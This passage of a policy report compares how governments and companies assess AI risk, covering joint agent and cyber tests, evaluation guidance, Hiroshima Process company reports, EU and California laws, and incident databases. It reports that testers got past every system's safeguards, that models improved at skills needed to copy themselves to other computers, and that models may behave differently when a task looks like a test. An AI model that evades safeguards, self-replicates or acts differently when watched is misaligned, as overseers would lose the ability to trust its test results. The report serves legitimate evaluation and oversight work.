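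The pass rate also mixes dangerous behaviour with incompetence. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task, and on the vague requests it failed if it could not use its tools. In English, agents were unable to complete about 30% of the innocent tasks. A government that read the smaller model's 23% as a measure of danger would count some clumsy but harmless behaviour as dangerous.

Two other AI models graded the same transcripts. One disagreed with the human graders in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. Both models were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter in Mandarin. How much such disagreement changes a score depends on whether the errors cancel out. If human graders passed 46 of 100 transcripts and a model disagreed on 30, the model's pass rate would be 76% if it were too lenient on all 30, but still 46% if half its errors were too lenient and half too strict.

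France and South Korea ran variations of the tests. The French team rewrote the judge's instructions so that the judge no longer had to guess whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew. The Korean team changed the setting that controls randomness and found no significant effect on safety scores. It also found that larger models usually behaved more safely, but one did worse than its smaller version on the fraud tasks, and the team could not establish why.

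The cyber tests show which settings affect results, but such findings can quickly become outdated. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 hard hacking puzzles and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each. The choice of puzzle set had the largest effect on the success rate. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. More randomness reduced one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but failed them on others, so a single attempt at each puzzle would have given a rather arbitrary picture of what the models could do.

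The three teams also doubled the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes), and success rates barely changed. A year later, UK AISI reported that raising the limit for newer agents increased their measured ability and changed how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A network that had fixed its limit based on the 2025 finding would have underestimated the models of 2026.

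In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each network member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the three. Kenyan staff wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran and scored them. Canada is rich, so income alone does not explain the division of work, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Some members therefore could not use these exercises to check the results for themselves. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the network after July 2025.

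### What the institutes have agreed

Since then the network has focused on common methods. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out the results in February 2026. The members agreed that testers should state their purpose before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, check their results for errors and report each test separately with its uncertainty. They also agreed that testers should make headline findings clear to non-specialists and consider several languages and cultures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) called this consensus preliminary.

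Few testers would object to those points, but the questions that members left open matter more for comparing countries. Members did not settle which tests to prioritise, how much detail to share about dangerous abilities, how strict a common report template should be, or how to test a complete AI product instead of the model inside it. They also differed on whether every test should start from an account of how an ability could lead to harm. Without such an account, it is hard to connect a test score to the likelihood and impact ratings in a risk register.

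Under the more specific guidance that followed in July 2026, testers should use the same scoring rules for every model but may vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little of what another can do. The American and British teams' approaches to the reading questions in the pilot were both legitimate under that rule. The guidance makes results comparable only between teams that put similar effort into getting the best performance from a model, and effort is difficult to standardise.

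NAAIMES also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest unseen. This makes final scores from small test sets less precise. With 100 questions, only 20 to 30 remain for the final score, and a result of 50% on 25 questions has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way, against about 10 points on all 100. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a very large test set could use a smaller share for adjustment.

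The document covers automated tests that other people have already built. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Governments rely on these methods most when judging serious misuse. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a US draft for comment until the end of March 2026, and that draft also concentrates on automated tests. After a meeting in Seoul in July, the network said it would turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

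### What governments publish

The British and American institutes publish different kinds of results, partly because their governments have asked them different questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of tests on more than 30 unnamed models to show how fast the most advanced models are improving. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Testers found ways past the safeguards of every system they tried, although some systems required far more effort than before.

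CAISI's published evaluations name the models tested, which often come from Chinese developers. According to NIST, the standards agency that hosts CAISI, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. Its reports usually describe how far a Chinese model trails the best American ones. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. These comparisons are useful to a government worried about competition, but they do not measure how dangerous the models are.

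| Publication | Models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, December 2025 | More than 30, unnamed | The length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles about every eight months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the most advanced models |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar on cyber to closed models released 4–7 months earlier |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Behind the leading American models on cyber |

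UK AISI said it would publish regular editions of its trends report, but its list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no second edition. It has instead published tests of individual models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are more current than the pooled report, but readers have to piece together the trend from separate posts.

Chinese researchers have their own test sets, such as ForesightSafety Bench. Scores on these can be compared with CAISI scores only if both teams tested the same model under similar settings. Because China is outside the network, no joint exercise has brought Chinese and Western testers' methods together as the pilot did for Britain, Singapore and the United States.

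### Models that two governments have tested

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, is the clearest case in which two governments tested the same model separately. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the most advanced models. The UK figure is lower, at 4–7 months, but it covers only cyber skills and applies to two models together. CAISI's estimate covers five areas and nine sets of tasks, as Hong reports in Digital Today.

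Results from a single institute can also differ by this much. In its trends report, UK AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models at four months with one group of tests and eight months with another. The two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro could therefore both be accurate. Both place the model months, not years, behind the leaders, but they differ too much in scope to show whether the British and American teams would get the same score on the same test.

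A joint test avoids mismatched scope. Britain and the United States have tested several models together, including versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before their release. In July 2026 they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company had released on 16 July and planned to make openly available by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives both governments a common result. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in one part of the test, the leading American models ran code of their choice on the target system in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none.

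Another part used a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. Evaluators gave Kimi K3 an initial foothold, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders responding to the attack. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. If two governments each made ten attempts using the same method, one could easily see no successes and the other three.

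The joint test produced a single set of findings, so it cannot show how far the British and American methods agree. To measure agreement, two institutes would have to test the same version of a model separately and exchange results before looking for errors, as the pilot teams did with the maths problems. That costs about twice as much, and a company about to release a model may not allow time for it. Repeating a small sample would be cheap, though, and 30 tasks out of several hundred would reveal an error as large as Singapore's faulty answer checker, provided that each team ran every task several times.

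### What a test report has to disclose

Readers can work out why two results differ only if the reports contain enough detail. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 earlier works on testing and interviewed ten experts. They recommend that a report explain its choices, assumptions and limitations. It should also include who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work.

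They then scored 20 reports from companies, independent testers and government institutes. A report got 2 points for a full account of an item, 1 for a minimal account and 0 for none. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on acknowledging their limitations (1.30) and worst on the selection and payment of testers (0.15) and on access and resources (0.35). The joint British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were among the better ones, at about 1.2, but neither got any points for selection and payment. The scores measure disclosure, not test quality, so a poor test with a detailed report could score well.

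When a test report omits what access the testers had, readers can't easily judge how well the results were checked. The pilot teams could correct their maths scores because they had each other's code, settings and transcripts. An outsider with only the published scores could not have found the faulty answer checker. Even when companies don't pay them, government testers often depend on those companies for voluntary access to models. UK AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft under such arrangements. A reader needs to know whether a company could end the access or ask for changes before publication.

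Rules so far do little to require this information. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, only eight asked for disclosure of how testers were chosen and paid, and only two for disclosure of access and resources.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, advises testers to withhold working methods for defeating safeguards and questions about weapons. It also advises withholding a large part of their ordinary test sets, because developers might train future models on published questions and make the test useless. But other governments cannot repeat a test whose questions are secret. To address this, ISED proposes sharing in layers, with a general description for the public, more for trusted governments, and the details of any weakness for the developer. A monitor outside that trusted group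 would see only the public layer.

Even a short public report can include a range of plausible scores. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other questions of the same kind, its score could plausibly lie between 74% and 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. This range covers only the variation that comes from the choice of questions. A different prompt can change the score by more than that, as the reading test in the pilot showed.

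### Age, language and behaviour under test

Even good test reports go out of date quickly. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every eight months, two governments that test the best available model six months apart will get results that differ by a factor of about 1.7, even with identical methods. UK AISI reported in 2026 that the doubling time had shortened. If it were four months, the factor would be 2.8. Anyone monitoring these results would therefore have to account for when each model was released and when it was tested. Many reports also cover a model version that the developer has since changed.

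None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined stated when its findings would expire. Testers could simply list the events that would require a new test, such as further training, new tools or the release of the model's weights. A government relying on a year-old result would then know if the testers no longer considered it valid.

Test results also depend on language. In the pilot, Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. That test measured knowledge, but the network acknowledged in February 2026 that safeguards can also work differently across languages. A country learns little about its own exposure from an English test if its residents mostly use the model in another language.

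Translating the tests does not fully solve the problem. The AI judges in the agent test disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute belongs to the network to check the Telugu and Hindi results. Translation also caused errors when a name changed in a task but not in the matching tool. Most tasks came from English-language sets, which may have no equivalent of a fraud that is common on Kenyan phones. Native speakers can cover such cases by writing their own tasks, as the Kenyan team did, but those tasks will differ from country to country. A network could give every member a shared core of translated tasks for comparison and let each add local ones for its own use.

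Models may also behave differently when something in the task suggests it is a test. NAAIMES advises testers to report any sign of this, but notes that it can happen without visible signs. If one institute builds realistic simulations and another uses obviously artificial ones, they could get different results from the same model, and neither could be sure how it would behave in ordinary use. Testers can reduce the problem by making tasks more realistic and by comparing test behaviour with records of real use, though developers hold most of these records.

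## Company reports under the G7 Hiroshima Process

AI developers know more about their models than any government tester does, and most of that knowledge stays inside the company. The G7's Hiroshima Process is the broadest international attempt to make some of it public in a common format. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

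### From the code to a published report

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and its ministers adopted a package of principles that December. The package includes a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-made content and helping to write technical standards. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, ministers promised to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD then wrote the questionnaire, tested it in the summer of 2024 and launched it in February 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

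According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 asked the OECD for ways to monitor organisations' voluntary adoption of the code. The G7 did not ask it to measure AI risk, and the questionnaire has no questions for governments.

A company can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. It must answer every question and attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD's rules, staff check that the company's country is eligible, that the form is complete and that the links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, though they may ask for supporting information, which is not published. The OECD then publishes the report in full and adds the company to a public list of participants.

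Companies are supposed to report again at least every 12 months. The OECD may remove a company that misses this deadline or whose conduct contradicts its report. OECD staff do not check the substance of the reports, so someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would have to discover the contradiction.

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how a company identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about those systems, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-made content, what safety research it funds, and how its work serves wider social goals. Companies could answer at any length, and the first 24 reports came to 500 pages. As a last step, the OECD analyses the reports together, which saves policymakers a lot of reading.

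### The first round

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported. Nine were Japanese and seven were American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Eighteen organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The OECD now counts 25 reports in the first round, because the Indian company Infosys submitted one at the end of December.

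The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, with Anthropic's at 10 and Microsoft's at 60. Japanese reports average 15 pages and American ones 28, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. But length is a poor guide to openness, and about a third of all the reports relied heavily on links to other documents.

Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), which the OECD published in September, analyses the first 20 reports. The OECD summarises the findings in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Many organisations attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms focus more on dangers to society as a whole and have more advanced tests. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but technical markers such as watermarks remain uncommon. Companies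 that sell to consumers publish documents about their models, while companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A country with many firms that sell to businesses could therefore look secretive in public reports even though those firms tell their customers a good deal.

These findings are a useful catalogue of what companies do, but they are less useful as a baseline because the summary attributes practices to "many", "most" or "a small number" of organisations without giving percentages. If the next review also finds that "many" companies test their models in this way, the two summaries will not show whether the practice has spread.

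Several companies told the OECD that writing a report had unexpectedly clarified roles and improved communication between their legal, technical and executive teams. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations and describe the results in a guest post on the OECD's site, also titled *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many of those interviewed valued this internal work as much as the published report. Companies wrote for different readers, including regulators, business customers, the public and their own employees. When the researchers presented a draft scoring system in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly.

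The objectors had an obvious interest in avoiding scores, but their argument has some merit. If one company reports that outsiders broke its safeguards six times last year, and another reports only that it takes security seriously, a simple scoring system could rank the second company higher. The first would then have a reason to disclose less next time or stop reporting. A monitor could reduce this problem by publishing totals for groups of companies instead of individual scores.

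### Why the reports were hard to compare

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework. They found that the framework's flexibility let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare.

Companies chose the scope and perspective of their own reports. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined company policies with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), while the rest combined the two perspectives or took another approach.

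Two companies can both report honestly and still leave a reader unable to tell which one tests its models more. For example, one hypothetical company might report that outside experts test all its models before launch, while another reports that outside experts spent 400 hours testing its latest model. The first report omits the amount of testing, and the second covers only one model.

Many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how, so companies tended to confirm that they had privacy policies and say little about what the policies required. Most organisations did not clearly separate existing measures from pilots and plans, and they rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some answers consisted largely of links. A company can change a linked page after the OECD has published the report, so later readers may not see what the company originally disclosed.

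Large developers of foundation models had the staff to answer in detail, but some gave short answers that pointed to their existing publications. Smaller developers often wrote at length about testing and only briefly about governance. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the closest public scrutiny may manage what they disclose more carefully. The study is fairly blunt about the reports from large companies, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings. One co-author has since moved to Amazon's cloud business.

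The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the reports. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. About half the respondents knew of the framework, but not in detail. Awareness among AI companies in general is probably lower, since people who follow such channels are more likely than most to have heard of it.

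Vague reports also weaken the incentive to take part. Companies with strong practices gain little if readers can't distinguish them from companies with weak ones, which have reason to oppose any change that would reveal the difference. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the questionnaire had submitted a report.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) describes separate tracks for organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* reports that the form has more questions with fixed answers and new questions about AI agents. The OECD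 particularly wanted to attract smaller firms. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that a report takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how quickly the company can gather the information.

The most pointed criticism of version 2.0 comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks. The study considers the new version an improvement. Its answer options refer to specific areas of risk, it asks about systemic risks with indicative thresholds, and one question invites companies to describe uses in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But it does not ask which AI risks a company is exposed to, or which measure deals with which risk, so a company could complete the form without naming any risk it faces.

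If a bank's supplier ticks "fraud" and "discrimination" in one place and "output filters" and "outside testing" in another, its answers don't show which measures address which risks. The outside testers may have looked for discrimination while the filters block fraudulent messages, or both measures may deal with discrimination and the company may do nothing about fraud. A ministry that has just rated AI-assisted fraud as a serious national threat would need to know which is true.

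Companies already have a model for such a link. Saeri and colleagues point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which requires an organisation to list every control with a written reason for including it or leaving it out. The Hiroshima form could include something shorter, such as a list of a company's five most serious risks, the main measure against each and the date that measure was last tested. Completing it would take more than four hours the first time, and some small firms would probably give up.

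| Problem in the first version | What version 2.0 does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Companies did not know whether to write as developers or deployers | Separates questions by role | Companies with several roles still have to choose what to cover |
| Open questions drew general answers | Offers more fixed answers | The same answer can describe thorough or superficial work |
| Questions lagged behind the technology | Adds questions on AI agents | Each revision interrupts the series |
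| Readers could not connect measures with risks | Mentions risk areas in the answer options | No question requires the connection |
| Nobody checked the answers | Keeps the same rule | The OECD still publishes without verifying |

Of the changes, fixed answers help comparison most because readers can count them, but they also discard information. A developer that pays 50 outsiders to attack every model for a month and one that asks a single engineer to try for an afternoon could both truthfully report that they do adversarial testing. The open-text answers in the first version let developers explain such differences, though few gave numbers.

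### Who reported in 2026

More than 50 companies had pledged to use version 2.0 when the OECD (2026) launched it. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next review. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November. Its public list gives publication dates and reporting quarters but no submission dates, so the group of 31 is the best guide to which companies met the deadline.

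| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere reported in 2026. One American entry on the list has no name. It is probably Google's, because the entry that matches Google's 2025 report also has no name. About 20 of the companies that the OECD named as pledgers, well under half, had reported by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI pledged but have no 2026 report on the list.

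No Chinese company reported in either year, nor did Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. The absent Chinese companies include the developers of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, two of the models that British and American institutes have tested. No company from Britain or Italy, both G7 members, has reported.

Nine of the 25 first-round organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had no new report by the end of November, although more than a year had passed since their last one. Under the original rules, the OECD could remove them from its list of participants for this, but when it announced version 2.0 it only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. A company can therefore be credited in the public archive for a description of its practices that is 18 months old.

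No full review of the 2026 reports seems to have appeared by early December. The OECD has begun its series of shorter articles on them, but the overall analyses by the OECD and by Bogen and colleagues cover only first-round reports.

### From companies to countries

The OECD's list gives a country for each report, but the number of reports per country mostly reflects who encouraged companies to take part and doesn't show how well those companies control their AI. France went from no reports to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Japan, which started the process, had the most reports in the first round.

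South Korea's only report in 2025 came from Fayston Preparatory School, which could take part because the OECD defines advanced AI broadly. If the reports were converted into national averages, a single school would represent the Korean AI industry, and the error would be hard to see once the names of the reporting organizations were removed.

Self-selection makes comparisons between countries unreliable even when the reporting companies are typical developers. Suppose that countries A and B each have 100 companies that develop AI. In A, 10 companies report, and 9 of them say that outsiders test their models. In B, 40 report, and 28 say so. Outside testing looks more common in A, at 90% of reporting companies against 70% in B. But nobody knows what the companies that don't report do, so the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 99% in A and from 28% to 88% in B.

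| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that report | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Share of reporting companies with outside testing | 90% | 70% |
| Share of all companies, if no silent company has it | 9% | 28% |
| Share of all companies, if every silent company has it | 99% | 88% |

The ranges overlap almost entirely, so the reports can't show which country does better. If 90 companies in each country reported, each range would be 10 points wide and most real differences between the countries would be visible. Monitors also don't know how many AI companies a country has, because anyone who develops or deploys advanced AI can participate and no authority keeps a register of such firms.

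The list files each report under one country, but a large developer does research in several and sells nearly everywhere. Google's 2025 report counts as American, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. For a resident of Kenya, the practices of American developers probably matter more than those of any Kenyan firm. Kenya supports the Hiroshima Process, but Kenyan firms could not report under the rules that Bogen and colleagues examined. Firms from twelve other supporters, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, could not report either.

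A more promising use of the reports is to track the companies that supply a country instead of those based in it. Suppose that a country with no reporting firms gets 45% of its AI services from supplier one, 25% from supplier two, 10% from supplier three and the rest from many small ones. If only suppliers one and three have current reports, companies with current reports provide 55% of the country's AI services. If supplier one lets its report lapse, the figure falls to 10%. This indicator would be easy to update once a country knew its market shares, and it would work for countries without an AI industry. It would measure how much a government can read about its suppliers, but a supplier could publish a full report and still manage its risks badly.

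Surveys like those run by financial regulators could provide each supplier's share in some sectors. In others, a monitor would have to rely on rougher indicators, such as how often companies name each supplier in their annual reports.

Company reports could also help a monitor interpret model tests. If a company reports that it has several layers of safeguards and a safety institute breaks through all of them, the report may be accurate but the safeguards weak. A monitor can match a report to a test only if the institute names the model, which Britain's did not do in its 2025 trends report.

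Comparing each company's reports over time should avoid most of these problems. Sixteen organisations have reports from both years, but the OECD changed the questionnaire between the two rounds. A company that newly mentions safeguards for AI agents may have adopted them in 2026, or the OECD may not have asked about them before. Bogen and colleagues recommend a stable core of questions, with separate modules that the OECD can revise. They also suggest that companies update their reports after a major change, such as a large jump in capability or a serious incident, which would suit fast-moving developers better than a fixed date.

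### Reports that the law requires

Some governments require developers of the most capable models to submit reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU's Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements. Signing it is optional, but companies that do not sign still have to satisfy the law in some other way.

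A developer that signs the code's chapter on safety gives the European Commission's AI Office a description of its general approach to risk and a separate report on each model. Each report must examine four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer must also explain how it analysed the risks and what safeguards it adopted. This supplies much of the connection between risks and measures that Saeri and colleagues found missing from the Hiroshima form.

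California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 relies more on publication. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above US$500 million. These developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment and any outside evaluators' role in it. They also send the state's emergency office regular, confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

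| | Hiroshima framework | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Eligible organisations that volunteer | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for the largest |
| Subject of the report | The organisation, its models or both | Each model, and the developer's general approach | Each new model, and the developer's general approach |
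| Risks to cover | The organisation chooses | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risks as the law defines them |
| Who can read it | Everyone | The AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Everyone, apart from redactions and the summaries on internal use |
| Penalty | Removal from the list of participants | Fines | Fines |

The European and Californian reports would be more useful for monitoring than the Hiroshima reports. The law determines who must report, so a missing report is informative. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025 and has not joined the Hiroshima reporting, but the AI Act still applies to any model with systemic risk that it offers in Europe. The act covers Chinese developers on the same terms. Each report also covers a particular model, so it can inform every country where people use that model.

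The two laws do not cover the same models, however. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Both thresholds may also miss a capable model trained with little compute, and *AI Act Documents* includes a recommendation that the EU explore criteria based on capability. It also includes a recommendation for a dedicated channel for employees to report problems to the AI Office, since a regulator that depends on a developer's own account has few other ways to learn that the account is wrong.

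Confidentiality is the main obstacle for an international monitor. The European reports contain the most detail, but outsiders may see only a summary or nothing, while the Hiroshima reports are fully public but much less detailed. The AI Office could help without disclosing individual reports by publishing totals, such as the number of models for which developers reported an unacceptable risk before adding safeguards. With so few developers, though, a total can reveal which one it refers to. If the total is one, and two of the three reporting companies say publicly that they found no such risk, everyone can identify the third.

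Neither law produces a national assessment. A report to the AI Office covers risks across the EU and would look much the same if the developer sold its model in Portugal but not in Poland. Measuring a country's exposure and defences would still require national data.

### What companies disclose elsewhere

Researchers can avoid the self-selection in the Hiroshima reports by choosing the companies themselves. Saeri and colleagues took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, used a language model to find passages on AI risk, and had people check the results for each company. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus about eight points.

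Because the study selected companies by size, its sample includes 26 Chinese companies alongside 89 American and 11 Japanese ones. It omits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly traded, so the study and the Hiroshima reports cover different parts of the industry. Most countries also have too few companies in the sample for a national comparison, with only five each from Britain and France.

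The companies tended to acknowledge familiar risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. These percentages are based on only 15 companies, the number in the sample that develop such AI. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measures against AI risks, but they rarely tied a measure to a particular risk. The gap that Saeri and colleagues found in the Hiroshima questionnaire therefore exists in corporate reporting generally.

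Saeri and colleagues suggest a remedy based on climate reporting. All large companies would report on a small common set of AI risks, and each would add the risks its industry is vulnerable to and those its role makes it responsible for. Climate reporting also began with inconsistent voluntary statements, followed by a common framework and then by law. They cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after reporting became compulsory. The analogy is weaker on measurement, because companies can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide but have no equivalent unit for AI risk.

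For national comparison, annual reports have the advantage that every listed company is already legally required to produce them. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies on British stock exchanges. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But Jaworski and Sutton classed only 4.3% of the 2025 reports as containing substantive disclosure, with a specific mechanism and concrete measures. Roughly nine in ten of the reports that mentioned AI risk therefore lacked substantive disclosure. A typical vague statement would be that AI is developing quickly and may affect the business.

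If other countries ran the same search, a monitor could cautiously compare the shares. Company law differs between countries, and lawyers in one may advise listing every conceivable risk while lawyers in another advise restraint. The search also makes mistakes. In a check against passages labelled by a person, 82% of the passages the model marked as AI risk were correct, and the model found 97% of the real ones. No second person labelled the passages independently, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

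The substantive share would probably work better in other settings than the total, since a company can add a sentence about AI to any report out of caution but can't easily invent a dated budget for dealing with it. Neither share is a good measure of the damage AI has done. Only seven reports in the collection disclosed a specific harm that AI had already caused.

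## Incident reports as a measure of risk

Companies rarely disclose the harm their AI has done, so most counts of AI incidents start from news reports. The largest count is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, keeps a much shorter list of harms and near harms.

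| Database | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, incidents and hazards | About 2,700 | About 4,600 | 70% |
| AI Incident Database | 233 | 362 | 55% |

In the first eight months of 2026, the OECD monitor added more than 4,600 entries, as many as in all of 2025. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who compiled the OECD figures, warn that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents. Both lists would grow if AI did more harm, but also if journalists simply wrote more about AI.

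### From news articles to a count

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily automated process that starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups with tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and each group gets the most common classification among its articles. For example, a group first classified as an incident is reclassified as a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.

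Another model reads three articles from highly ranked outlets and fills in details such as the type of harm, the severity and the country. The software then finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It gives the average number of new entries a day as 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor's totals work out to about 13 a day in 2025 and 19 a day in 2026.

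The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. A wrongful arrest based on facial recognition might make the news when the police release the suspect, when he sues them and when a court rules a year later. The monitor might count this one incident as three. This inflates the count most for events that journalists cover over a long period.

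The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries with them. Until that work is complete, part of the growth between 2024 and 2025 could come from the switch. Totals for past years can also change. In February 2026, the OECD's secretary-general put the 2025 average at 324 entries a month, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). That is about 3,900 for the year, or 700 fewer than the total Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh published in November. Two years are best compared using totals taken from the monitor on the same day.

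### Why the two lists differ more than tenfold

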